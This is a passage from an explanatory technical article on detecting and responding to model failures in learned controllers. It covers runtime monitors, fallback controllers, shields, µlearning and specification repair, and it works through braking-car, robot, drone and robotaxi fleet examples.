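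If the sensors can't detect an obstacle until it is 30 m away, the car has to make these tests routinely. Each result applies only to the stretch of road where the car braked. Designers could use a rain sensor or thermometer to decide when to test or slow down. These sensors give evidence earlier, but it is weaker because a wet road may have enough grip and ice may be present under a clear sky.

### Allowing for sensor error in the proof

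A statistical threshold is not backed by a proof. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive monitors that tolerate measurement error and keep the guarantee, provided every reading is within a known limit Δ of the true value. Their simpler monitor takes two consecutive readings and checks whether any true values within Δ of them would fit the model. The controller must also leave enough margin to be safe for every true value within Δ of the reading.

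This monitor can miss a gradual drift. In the paper's example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed with an error of at most 0.1, and the model assumes that speed is constant. Suppose the readings are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Each consecutive pair passes because the two readings differ by less than 0.2. But the first reading puts the true speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the third puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, so no constant speed fits all three. A second version of the monitor carries forward the range of possible true values and raises an alarm at the third reading.

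Suppose the braking car's designers set Δ at 0.3 m/s, three times the standard deviation of the sensor's error. The pairwise monitor then accepts any deviation up to 0.6 m/s per step. If the readings were exact, a shortfall of 0.4 m/s per step would never trigger it, even as the car hit the obstacle. The version with a memory would give an alarm after two steps, when the total shortfall reached 0.8 m/s. However, if the sensor's errors are normally distributed, about 0.3 per cent of readings would break the assumption that no error exceeds Δ.

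Mitsch and Platzer measured false alarms and missed violations in simulations with random sensor error. For a train controller, the monitor wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the steps that fitted the model, and essentially every step it passed was correct. For the water tank, it wrongly rejected 7 per cent, and 6 per cent of the steps it passed were violations. For an aircraft avoidance manoeuvre, it wrongly rejected 19 per cent, though this figure comes from only five short runs. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly.

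*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) reports that tolerances in the model and proof made such monitors usable with several controllers on a simulated robot. A tolerance can't be too wide, because the controller has to be safe for everything the monitor accepts. The braking car's 30 m is enough for a loss of up to 1.33 m/s² of braking, so a monitor that accepted a larger loss would accept transitions that lead to a collision.

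### A hazard outside the model's variables

The model monitor for the braking car tracks the car's position, speed and acceleration, and the obstacle's position. If a truck follows 10 m behind, it affects none of these variables until it hits the car. The car brakes at 8 m/s² as predicted, and every transition passes the monitor's check. After 1.6 seconds the truck hits the car and pushes it forwards, so the car's speed no longer fits the model and the monitor gives its first alarm.

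The theorem behind the monitor is still correct. Mitsch and Platzer first prove their 2016 result for systems in which nothing outside the model changes. They then show that other variables, such as the temperature of the water in their tank example, may change freely as long as they don't appear in the model, the safety condition or the monitor. For the braking car, the gap to the truck is formally the same kind of variable, because the safety condition covers only the obstacle. The monitor correctly establishes that the car won't reach the obstacle under its own braking, but it doesn't check whether the car and the truck will collide.

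Some hazards missing from the model affect a modelled variable before they cause harm. A strong tailwind, for example, would reduce the measured deceleration as soon as the car braked, whereas a truck would affect the car's motion only by hitting it.

### Residuals, disagreement and novelty

Other detectors need no formal proof and use different evidence. The table shows how four of them would respond to the slippery road and to the truck.

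| Detector | Road allows only 4 m/s² | Truck 10 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction residual | Alarm about 0.4 s into full braking | Alarm at the impact |
| Disagreement between models | Warning before braking, but on dry roads too | No warning |
| Novelty detector on a front camera | Alarm when a wet road comes into view, if all training images were dry | No warning |
| Check for a truck within 61.7 m | No warning | Alarm before braking |

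A *prediction residual* is the observed value minus the predicted one. The 0.4-second speed check is a residual detector. Besides using the yes-or-no result, engineers can track the residual's size over time. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, similarly proposes recording the safety margins a controller keeps in simulation and comparing them with the margins during operation. Suppose the braking car always stops 5 m short of the obstacle in simulation, but after a year on the road it stops only 3 m short. Its brakes now deliver about 7.4 m/s², which is within the proved tolerance, so the model monitor gives no alarm, but the smaller margin would still reveal the wear. Mitsch presents this as a research challenge and gives no test results.

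Residuals reveal a model error only if it affects behaviour the system uses. Errors can also cancel out, as when a tailwind hides the effect of brakes that are stronger than modelled.

Before the car acts, a deployed system could compute the spread of predictions across an ensemble, which SPiDR uses as a training penalty. A wide spread means that at least some of the models are wrong. If the models assume decelerations between 4 and 8 m/s², their predictions for full braking differ on every road, because the spread depends on the models and not on the road. The spread can show that the result of full braking is uncertain, but only a residual can show which model is right. The models may also all make the same wrong prediction, as they do when all of them leave out the truck.

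A novelty detector scores how different an observation is from the training data, without predicting the next state. Designers often use the training data to set the threshold for an alarm. If the threshold flags the most unusual 1 per cent of training observations, a system that makes ten observations a second would have about six false alarms a minute in ordinary conditions. Requiring several unusual observations in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection.

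Novelty is also a poor measure of danger. A new style of road sign can score as more novel than a thin layer of ice. A detector that uses only the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle won't flag a truck behind the car, because neither input reflects it. A detector that scores each variable separately can miss a dangerous combination, such as rain and a close truck, if each is common in the training data but the two never occur together there.

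### Checking a named assumption directly

If designers have written down an assumption, they can often test it without a model of motion. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests such a check on a simulated mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when methane is present, to avoid an explosion. The shield's designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. A component checks this assumption at every step. If high water and methane do occur together, the system pauses the agent and repairs the shield's rules.

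The assumption held during training but could fail in the deployment tests. An agent with a fixed shield that enforced both rules met its requirements throughout training but in none of the deployment tests. The agent with the check and the repair met them in every test, across ten training runs. Two standard constrained reinforcement learning methods satisfied the constraints in training but succeeded in about 1 per cent of deployment tests.

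In a second experiment, based on the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine used oxygen at twice the assumed rate once its supply fell below a threshold. Fixed shields that relied on the assumed rate failed, while the adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every test.

These success rates measure detection and repair together. Georgescu and colleagues counted a pump run as a success if it met the repaired rules, which no longer require pumping while methane is present. The check also received each condition as either true or false, so the mine-pump results don't show how often a noisy methane sensor would cause false alarms or how long the check would take to respond.

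The mine-pump check triggers once both hazards are present and the original rules conflict. This was early enough because the agent could safely wait for the methane to clear. A car between an obstacle and a truck can't wait, so its check has to trigger earlier. A rear sensor that detects any truck within 61.7 m warns the car before it needs to brake, when it may still have time to slow down.

The assumption that at most one other aircraft is nearby can also be checked early. Choi and colleagues' air taxi system can count the other taxis inside the conflict range of 4,600 feet and raise an alarm when there are two. Two taxis flying straight at each other at 110 knots each take about 6.5 seconds to go from that range to the required separation of 2,200 feet.

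Designers can get earlier warning by counting taxis within a larger range, but this causes more unnecessary alarms. A range of 6,000 feet would give about 10 seconds of warning. In sparse, evenly spread traffic, two other taxis would be inside it about 2.9 times as often as inside the smaller range, and many of them would never have come into conflict. The sensors can also miss a taxi, in which case the assumption may appear to hold when it has failed.

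## Choosing what the system does after an alarm

After an alarm, the system can block a single action, slow down, hand control to a simpler controller, stop, ask a person for help, or lift restrictions that no longer make sense. The choice depends mainly on how much time is left to act and whether the response relies on the assumption that failed.

An alarm from the controller monitor is easier to handle than one from the model monitor. It means that the policy has proposed an action that the verified model forbids. The model may still be correct, so the system can replace the action and keep its guarantee. An alarm from the model monitor means that the model is wrong, so any response that designers verified with it may also have lost its guarantee. On the slippery road, for example, the car's verified response is to brake fully from 30 m, which ends in a collision.

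### Handing over to a trusted controller

The usual design for a handover is the *Simplex architecture*. It combines a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that designers have proved safe, and a switch. The switch must give control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, trace shielding back to ideas like this. In the braking car example, the system switches from a learned policy to full braking, the simple controller, at 30 m. Switching at 24 m would be too late.

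Waiting until the last safe moment to intervene has drawbacks too. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note that a system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck before finishing its task. Their shield checks several steps ahead. If it finds a danger, it simulates its own future corrections and picks the safe action that leads to the most reward. In their grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path. However, they assume that a verified fallback controller is already available.

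After a model alarm, handing over to the fallback controller is justified only if the controller's safety proof doesn't rely on the premise that has failed. A fallback designed for braking of 4 m/s² meets this condition on the slippery road, but it has to take over at least 50 m from the obstacle.

### Real-DRL: a fallback that updates its model

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) recalculates the fallback controller at the moment it takes over. The system lets a robot keep learning on the real machine, using a learned policy called the student and a physics-based fallback controller called the teacher.

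1. The designers set limits on the robot's state, such as its height and speed, and mark out a smaller inner zone that leaves a buffer.
2. The student controls the robot inside the inner zone.
3. When the state reaches the edge of this zone, a trigger gives control to the teacher.
4. The teacher uses the latest sensor reading to update a linear model of the robot's motion. It then sets a target inside the inner zone and computes a control rule that steers towards it.
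5. Once the robot is back in the inner zone, the student takes over again. The student also trains on the teacher's actions, so it needs rescuing less often.

The proof tracks a number V, which measures the robot's squared distance from the target. V is scaled so that the robot is within its limits whenever V is below 1. Under the teacher's control,

V(t + 1) < αV(t) + m,

where α is the fraction of V that remains after each step and m is the most that model error can add. Suppose α is 0.8 and the robot is certain to be in the inner zone once V falls below 0.49. If m is 0.05, V falls to about 0.25 or less and the student can resume. If m is 0.15, V may settle at 0.75, so the robot stays safe but the teacher may never hand back control. If m is 0.25, V can rise above 1 and the guarantee fails.

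The designers therefore still need a limit on the model error. The teacher checks this limit while running by comparing each predicted state with the observed one. If the error is too large, it adds a correction to its action to cancel the difference. This works only if the actuators have spare capacity. On the slippery road, the car would have to brake harder to make up the missing 4 m/s², but the tyres have no more grip.

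Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. A policy trained in a simulator with random friction and delays failed to keep the robot safe, even when it kept learning on the real robot. With Real-DRL, the robot stayed safe. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student could keep the robot safe with the teacher switched off. The full system also handled new combinations of disturbances, including kicks, a side push and a dropped load of about 1.8 kg. These tests show that the design can work on hardware, but they covered too few conditions to establish a low failure rate.

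A second test used simulated rough ground with unexpected ice. Two earlier Simplex-type designs failed, one by falling and the other by hitting an obstacle. Real-DRL finished the course in 45 seconds. The teacher alone finished in 56 seconds and used 23 per cent more energy. This suggests that the safety came from the teacher and that learning added speed and efficiency, although Mao and colleagues report only one outcome for each method.

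Updating the fallback takes time. Computing the control rule took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 150 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. At 20 m/s, a car travels 3 m in 150 milliseconds, more than half of the 5 m the braking car had to spare.

### RECREG: learning the fallback from experience

Real-DRL needs a physical model to start from. RECREG can work without one because it learns a backup policy alongside the task policy. The backup policy minimizes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, regardless of reward.

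Whenever the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If the risk exceeds the limit for that step, the backup policy acts instead. The limits for all steps add up to no more than the total risk allowed, so small risks can't accumulate past it. With a total of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, an even split allows 0.001 per cent per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli consider too cautious in most cases. The task policy also learns to give each blocked action a value of zero. Otherwise it might keep proposing a dangerous action because it expects a high reward.

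If the transition probabilities are known, the shield can calculate the risk exactly and is safe from the start of training. If they are unknown, it can estimate them by counting transitions, or learn the risk directly. The guarantee for the counting method requires a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ).

H is the number of steps within which the danger of an action must become apparent, ε′ is the allowed error in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed chance that the estimate is wrong. With 100 states, 5 actions, H = 30, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 8 billion visits per combination, not counting a constant factor.

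Methods often need far less data in practice than such worst-case formulas require. The bigger problem is that "every combination" includes the dangerous ones, so a car on a public road can't learn a new backup policy this way after an alarm. It would have to learn the policy beforehand, and the old counts would mislead it if the road had changed since.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the version with known probabilities in four small environments. It exceeded the required safety probability in three. In the fourth, a media-streaming task, it reached 95.1 per cent, short of the required 96 but within measurement error. They also tested a version with a learned world model in a more complex environment, *Seaquest*, this time requiring the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The learned backup cut the violation rate from 0.18 to 0.025 per cent, with no loss of reward.

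### Drones that hover

Some machines have a simple way to wait, as a drone does by hovering. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates five drones that serve as flying base stations and must stay 30 m apart. The drones send each other their positions, and a shield uses these to check each move in advance. If a move would bring a drone too close to another, the shield makes it hover and stop sending data.

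With the shield, the drones never broke the distance limit in 100 test episodes. Two learning methods without it had violation rates of 10 and 20 per cent. The shield also lowered the data rate to 50 megabits per second, from about 65.

The zero is unsurprising, because the shield blocks every offending move and the simulated drones move in exact one-metre steps. Peng and colleagues also assume that each drone already has a flight controller that keeps the minimum distance, and that position messages arrive on a separate, reliable channel. If a message were lost, the shield could allow a move towards a drone whose position it hadn't received. Wind could push a hovering drone into another's path. Hovering also drains the battery, so it can only be a temporary response.

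### Justified Speculative Control: lifting the restrictions

A fallback controller replaces the learner after an alarm. Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, instead gives the learner more freedom. It repeats four steps.

1. The model monitor checks whether the previous state, the last action and the new state fit the verified model.
2. If they fit, the controller monitor rules out all unverified actions, and the learner chooses from the rest.
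3. If they don't fit, the learner may choose any action.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learner updates its estimates from the result.

The check uses only the latest transition, so the restrictions return as soon as one transition passes. A single disturbance lifts them for one cycle. On a slippery road, they would stay off for as long as the car braked hard enough to reveal the low grip. The guarantee doesn't necessarily return with the restrictions, because the proof covers a system that has followed the model from the start, and the disturbance may have left the car too close to stop.

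In the cruise-control experiments, the car behind can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. The table compares the restricted learner with ordinary Q-learning after 100,000 training steps. Q-learning stores a value for every state and action. "Fell behind" means that the car lost track of the one in front, and "steady" means that it neither crashed nor fell behind.

| Environment | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
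|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% chance of a position error at each step | Justified Speculative Control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| 5% chance of a position error at each step | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restricted learner avoided crashes mostly by dropping back, and it followed the other car properly from fewer than 4 per cent of starting states. Ordinary Q-learning was also a weak baseline, because it crashed almost as often after 100,000 steps as after 1,000.

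Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that, after a failed check, rewards the unrestricted learner for moving closer to behaviour that fits the model. With a 5 per cent chance of error, this variant crashed from 2 starting states and the original from 3. At 25 per cent the counts were 16 and 18, and at 50 per cent they were 34 and 41. The variant crashed from fewer starting states each time, but the largest difference was 7 out of 12,848.

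The experiments used tabular learning on a toy problem with two state variables, three actions and a coarse grid. A real car has far too many states for such a table. It's also unclear whether lifting the restrictions after an alarm helped, because no version kept them in place. With a 5 per cent error rate, the restrictions still applied on about 95 per cent of steps, which probably explains most of the low crash count.

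### Should restrictions disappear when danger is greatest?

An obvious objection to this method is that when a failed check shows that something unexpected is happening, the system permits every action the designers had ruled out, including acceleration and swerving. The learner has also had little practice in such states, so its choice may be close to random.

But a restriction derived from a false model may forbid the only safe action. Suppose the obstacle ahead of the braking car is actually another car, 30 m away and moving steadily at 15 m/s. The safety filter assumes the obstacle is stationary, so it requires full braking. If a truck is following 10 m behind, as in the earlier example, the truck hits the braking car in less than two seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² would have been safe. The car would match the other car's speed after 2.5 seconds, about 24 m behind it, and the truck driver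 could slow down with about 7 m to spare.

The reply shows that keeping every restriction can cause a crash, but not that the learner would find the safe action without them. This car's policy receives only the car's own speed and the distance ahead, so a truck it can't detect won't lead it to brake gently.

On a public road, it therefore makes more sense to lift only the restrictions that depend on the failed assumption. If the obstacle is moving, the rule for stationary obstacles no longer applies, but limits on speed and sudden swerving still do. Designers can prepare a replacement rule for moving obstacles in advance. This is close to the idea behind µlearning, a later method by Fulton and Platzer that uses several verified models. Lifting every restriction is easier to justify in a simulator, or when every permitted action is known to end in a crash.

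### What stopping and pulling over assume

Even stopping assumes that the place is safe to stop in and that anyone behind can stop too. Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, warned in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on hard braking (recall 24E-067) that someone driving close behind is more likely to run into a car that brakes unexpectedly. In an earlier recall report, Cruise described a crash in which its car stopped to avoid a speeding vehicle that seemed about to turn right. The company maintained that stopping was the less dangerous option.

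A more serious case followed in San Francisco in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the next lane (Insurance Journal, 2023). A Cruise car could not stop in time, hit the pedestrian and then dragged them. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the dragging to the car's software, which misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying the defect could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". The recall covered 950 units of the software.

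Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under or against the car. Here the car pulled over because of a wrong diagnosis, which made a normally reasonable manoeuvre harmful. A safer rule after an impact is to stay still until there is evidence that moving won't hurt anyone.

### When many cars ask for help at once

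A person can often resolve a situation that the software can't, but only if there is time. At full speed, the braking car covers its last 30 m in 1.5 seconds, which is too little time for a remote operator to understand the scene and reply. Asking for help works better when the car has already stopped safely or can keep driving safely while it waits.

Human help also depends on few cars needing it at once. Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If cars send 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If one event raises this to 60 a minute for half an hour, 600 requests pile up and the last car in the queue waits 15 minutes. Planners who base staffing on the normal rate assume that requests are independent, which is the same mistake as ignoring rain when estimating how often two hazards coincide.

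Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requests came at once, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. Waymo wrote that the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it was giving the cars information about outages so they could cross more decisively.

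The event that triggers an alarm can also cut off the help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that stalled robotaxis could obstruct the response to an earthquake or fire. A Stanford CIS analysis notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars might have to be moved first to clear the road. A system that handles each car's request separately may not find the right order. A fleet therefore needs a rule for what a car does when nobody answers, and a way to give one coordinated response when hundreds of cars raise the same alarm.

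The Cruise and Waymo cases are evidence about fallbacks, which a learned policy would also need. Neither case tests a pure reinforcement-learning policy. Both involve complete driving systems with many components, and the companies' accounts concern collision detection and requests for confirmation.

### Matching the response to the alarm

The table applies these considerations to the braking car and to a fleet of such cars. The distances assume a speed of 20 m/s.

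| Type of alarm | Time available | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The policy proposes a forbidden action, but the model still fits | One control cycle | Replace the action with a verified one |
| Brakes are weaker than before but within the proved tolerance | Hours or days | Keep driving, record the trend and book a repair |
| Sensors report unfamiliar conditions, but motion still fits the model | Seconds to minutes | Slow down gently; test the brakes if the road behind is clear |
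| A truck comes closer than 61.7 m, with no obstacle in view | Several seconds | Slow down gently until both hazards are avoidable |
| Brakes deliver only 4 m/s², with the obstacle more than 50 m away | Up to a few seconds | Hand over to a fallback designed for 4 m/s², if the road behind is clear |
| Brakes deliver only 4 m/s², with the obstacle less than 50 m away | None | Brake fully to reduce the impact speed, unless a truck behind makes that worse |
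| The obstacle is moving, although the model says it can't | One or two seconds | Drop only the rule for stationary obstacles and use one prepared for moving traffic |
| The car has hit something and can't tell what | Seconds to minutes, once stopped | Stay still until sensors or a person confirm that moving is safe |
| One stopped car can't interpret the scene | Minutes | Ask a person, with a set response if no answer comes |
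| Many cars raise the same alarm together | Minutes | Apply one rule to the whole fleet and keep operators for the exceptions |

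## Correcting the model and restoring a guarantee

A fallback controller keeps a system safe after an alarm, usually by making it slower or less useful. To regain a guarantee for normal operation, the system needs both a model that fits the new conditions and evidence that its controller is safe under that model. Designers can prepare several models in advance and use observations to rule out the wrong ones. They can also rewrite the rules a shield uses, or train a new policy and test it against real data.

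### Keeping several verified models

Model update learning, or µlearning, is a 2019 method by Fulton and Platzer for systems whose designers don't know which model is right. It starts with a finite set of models, each with its own controller, safety proof and pair of ModelPlex monitors. The algorithm restricts the actions of an ordinary reinforcement learner:

```
models = all the verified models
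repeat until the task ends:
    from the second step on:
        remove each model whose model monitor rejects
        (previous state, last action, current state)
    permitted = actions that the controller monitor
                of every remaining model allows
    action = the learner's choice from permitted
    carry out the action and observe the next state and reward
    update the learner
```

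The safety theorem states that every state the system reaches is safe if one of the initial models is accurate, even if nobody knows which one. The accurate model's monitor accepts every real transition, so the algorithm never removes that model. Every permitted action must therefore satisfy that model's controller monitor, and the model's original safety proof applies throughout.

The theorem also assumes that some action is always safe under all the remaining models. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from an obstacle, has no such action if one of its models limits braking to 4 m/s². Designers must choose starting conditions that keep the car out of such states.

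Removing a model gives the learner more freedom, so Fulton and Platzer added an active version that sometimes forces the learner to take an action that would rule out a model. The action must still be safe under every remaining model. If every state offers a safe action that distinguishes a particular wrong model from the accurate one, the probability that the wrong model remains falls to zero over time.

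A badly chosen experiment can waste the only opportunity to learn. In one counterexample, a system has one chance to set a variable x to 0 or 1. After that, x grows at a rate of 0, 5 or x, depending on which model is correct. Setting x to 0 can rule out the rate of 5, but the other two models both predict that x will then stay at 0, so the system can never tell them apart.

### Changing the equations, controller and proof together

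Designers can produce the set of models by modifying a verified one. A *verification-preserving model update* takes a model and the script that proves it safe, and produces a new model with a new proof. If designers changed only the equations, the old controller might be unsafe under the new ones.

Suppose the car's original model says that full braking reduces its speed at exactly B = 8 m/s². An update that adds a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² changes three things:

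- **Equations:** the deceleration becomes B plus an unknown amount between −1 and 1 m/s².
- **Controller:** the required stopping distance changes from v²/2B to v²/2(B − 1), or from 25 m to 28.6 m at 20 m/s.
- **Proof:** the script uses the new distance and shows that it is sufficient for every permitted disturbance.

Another update changes the model of an obstacle from stationary to moving in a circle. The new controller keeps away from the whole circle instead of one point. If the circle has a radius of 5 m and its centre is 40 m ahead on the road, the car must be able to stop within 35 m.

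Fulton and Platzer's library also contains updates that fill in measured parameter values or replace worst-case bounds with closer approximations. One update needs no initial model. It searches for linear differential equations that fit recorded data, then computes a controller and a proof for them, but it works only for some linear equations.

Updates take too much computation to be convenient at run time, so designers usually apply them beforehand, which requires anticipating how the model might fail.

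### Fewer crashes in simulated cruise control

Fulton and Platzer compared µlearning with Justified Speculative Control, their earlier method that lifts restrictions after a model alarm. In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor p multiplied the effect of each acceleration command. The simulator drew a new p for each episode of at most 100 steps and kept it constant within the episode.

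Over 1,000 training episodes, µlearning had no safety violations, crashed 204 fewer times than Justified Speculative Control, and earned much more reward. µlearning could identify p from a prepared set of models, so the comparison shows the value of having the right model available but doesn't test what happens when the true model is missing. The researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand for this prototype, so the machine-checked proofs did not cover the code that ran.

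Keeping p constant matters because the algorithm never restores a model it has removed. A car that rules out weak braking on a dry road would have no protection on ice. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it and then had to avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models between the two tasks. Restoring the models is safe only if the state at the end of one task is a safe starting state for every model of the next. For the braking car, restoring the models at 20 m/s would require at least 50 m of clear road if the set included braking of 4 m/s².

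*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule with models sampled from the learner's uncertainty about the dynamics. It enforces the safety constraints on a finite set of these models at once, as a practical substitute for finding the worst possible model. The guarantee depends on whether the samples represent the real system well enough.

### Telling strong brakes from weak ones

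Suppose the braking car has two candidate models that differ only in their braking limits, 8 and 4 m/s². While neither has been ruled out, the car has to assume the 4 m/s² limit and, at 20 m/s, start braking fully 50 m from the obstacle.

Gentle braking can't eliminate either model, because their predictions differ only when the policy demands more than 4 m/s². A demand of 6 m/s² produces 6 m/s² in one model and 4 m/s² in the other, so the gap between their predicted speeds grows by 2 m/s every second. With a demand of 8 m/s², the gap grows twice as fast, and the same sensor can be used to distinguish the models in half the time.

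The table applies the earlier brake test to the two models. The test has to start while at least 50 m remain, and here the car requests braking at 8 m/s² at exactly 50 m. After 0.4 seconds, it compares its speed with the models' predictions.

| | Brakes deliver 8 m/s² | Brakes deliver 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 0.4 s | 16.8 m/s | 18.4 m/s |
| Distance left | 42.6 m | 42.3 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 17.6 m | 42.3 m |
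| Model eliminated | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| What the car does next | Can release the brakes and brake again later | Keeps braking and stops at the obstacle |

If the car instead started the test 45 m from the obstacle and the brakes delivered only 4 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. A real car should start the test more than 50 m away, because the calculation doesn't allow for brake delay or an error in the measured distance.

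Neither model includes the truck, so both would permit this test even with the truck 10 m behind. On a dry road, the gap would shrink to about 5.7 m before the truck matched the car's speed. On a slippery road, the car would have to keep braking and the truck would hit it.

### When no model is left

If the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the test contradicts both models and the algorithm removes them. The pseudocode then permits every action, including accelerating towards the obstacle. It allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, and when no models remain, every action meets that condition.

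The safety theorem assumes that the set contains an accurate model, so it doesn't cover an empty set. An implementation should therefore check whether the set is empty before it computes the permitted actions and, if it is, hand control to a fallback controller. For the car, the fallback could use the strictest limits from the original set and slow down. No proof guarantees that those limits are sufficient, because they come from models that have all failed.

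Designers can make an empty set less likely by giving each model a range. One model could cover braking between 4 and 8 m/s² and require the car to leave enough room to stop at 4 m/s². The other could cover 8 m/s² and above. A measured deceleration of 6 m/s² would then eliminate only the second model, and the car would keep its guarantee. A single model covering 4 m/s² and above would also be safe, but no stop on a dry road could eliminate it, so the car would have to follow the 50 m rule permanently.

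Sensor noise can also cause µlearning to remove the accurate model. With the noisy speed sensor from the monitoring example, checks 0.1 seconds apart rejected a correct model about 16 per cent of the time. A false alarm in a monitor causes an unnecessary response, but in µlearning it can permanently remove the only model that keeps the car safe. Designers therefore need to require stronger evidence for removing a model than for slowing the car.

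### Repairing the rules behind a shield

µlearning can only choose among models that designers prepared. Georgescu and colleagues let the system rewrite its own rules after it observes something they exclude. Their shield enforces a specification of the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system will meet these guarantees". If an assumption fails, the specification no longer determines what the shield should do.

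In the mine-pump example, the assumption fails when high water and methane occur together, and the guarantees then require opposite actions. The repair takes four steps.

1. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed events.
2. A second program checks whether any controller could meet all the original guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If so, it computes a new shield.
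3. If not, it produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation.
4. The first program uses the counter-strategy to weaken the guarantees, and the second computes a shield for the new rules.

For the pump, the repair changes "run the pump after high water" to "run the pump after high water if there is no methane". The researchers prove that the repaired rules allow the observed events, that some controller can satisfy them, and that the repair never strengthens an assumption or a guarantee. The new shield also permits an action in the state where the agent stopped.

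Weaker rules can leave a serious problem unsolved. Under the repaired pump rule, the mine could still flood if methane persisted. Georgescu and colleagues therefore also required high water to eventually clear. No controller can meet that requirement if methane never clears, so they had to assume that methane-free periods keep recurring. The check made this assumption explicit, but someone still has to find out whether it is true of the mine.

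The earlier results showed that the repaired shield kept working when the pump's assumption failed. The rewards show what the repair cost.

| Pump controller | Success in deployment tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, original | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed rules, repaired in advance | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned policy, original shield with both guarantees | 0% | −747 |
| Learned policy, shield repaired at run time | 100% | −765 |

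The learned policy with the repaired shield succeeded as often as the fixed repaired controller and earned much more reward. It benefited from being able to choose when to pump, whereas the fixed controller always followed the same strategy. It did only slightly worse than the learned policy under the original shield.

In *Seaquest*, the submarine was supposed to reach the depth of every diver and never run out of oxygen. When oxygen ran down faster than assumed, it couldn't always do both. The repair kept the oxygen guarantee and dropped the requirement to reach some of the depths. Average reward in the deployment tests was 59 with the run-time repair and 76 with a shield designed with the correct oxygen rule. With only five training runs each, this difference could be due to chance. Two standard constrained learning methods also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but they were so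 cautious that they earned only 20 and 22.

### When a weaker guarantee is not acceptable

The soundness theorem allows the repair to weaken any guarantee, including one that people consider essential. Suppose the car must brake fully 30 m from an obstacle but never with a truck less than 61.7 m behind, on the assumption that the two situations never coincide. When they do, one repair is to brake fully only if no truck is close. A controller can satisfy this new rule and still let the car hit the obstacle. Designers should therefore state in advance which guarantees a repair may weaken, and what the system must do if it can't keep the others.

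The repair also needs time and a specification that has the right variables. The agent has to wait while the programs run, which a car that needs to brake can't do. Georgescu and colleagues warn that repeated repairs could become slow for large specifications. The pump's specification already included methane and high water, so the repair only had to change how they relate. The repair couldn't produce a rule about trucks if the specification had no variable for them.

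### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

Engineers may instead correct the simulator and train a new policy in it. They need to know whether that policy is safe in the real environment before they run it there. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) estimates the new policy's cost from runs of the policy already in use. Its method, Dejavu, replaces the old policy only if the new one passes a statistical test.

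The method applies importance sampling, described earlier for test conditions, to the policy's actions. Suppose the old policy brakes early on 80 per cent of approaches and late on 20 per cent, while the new policy would brake early on 60 per cent and late on 40 per cent. Each logged approach with early braking counts 60/80 = 0.75 times, and each with late braking counts 40/20 = 2 times. If 1,000 logged approaches include 4 near misses after early braking and 6 after late braking, the estimate for the new policy is 4 × 0.75 + 6 × 2 = 15 near misses, a rate of 1.5 per cent compared with 1 per cent for the old policy.

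An estimate below the limit isn't enough, because it could be low by chance. Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound U on the reweighted cost and accepts the new policy if

U + c ≤ ℓ,

where ℓ is the cost limit and c allows for costs after each recorded run ends.

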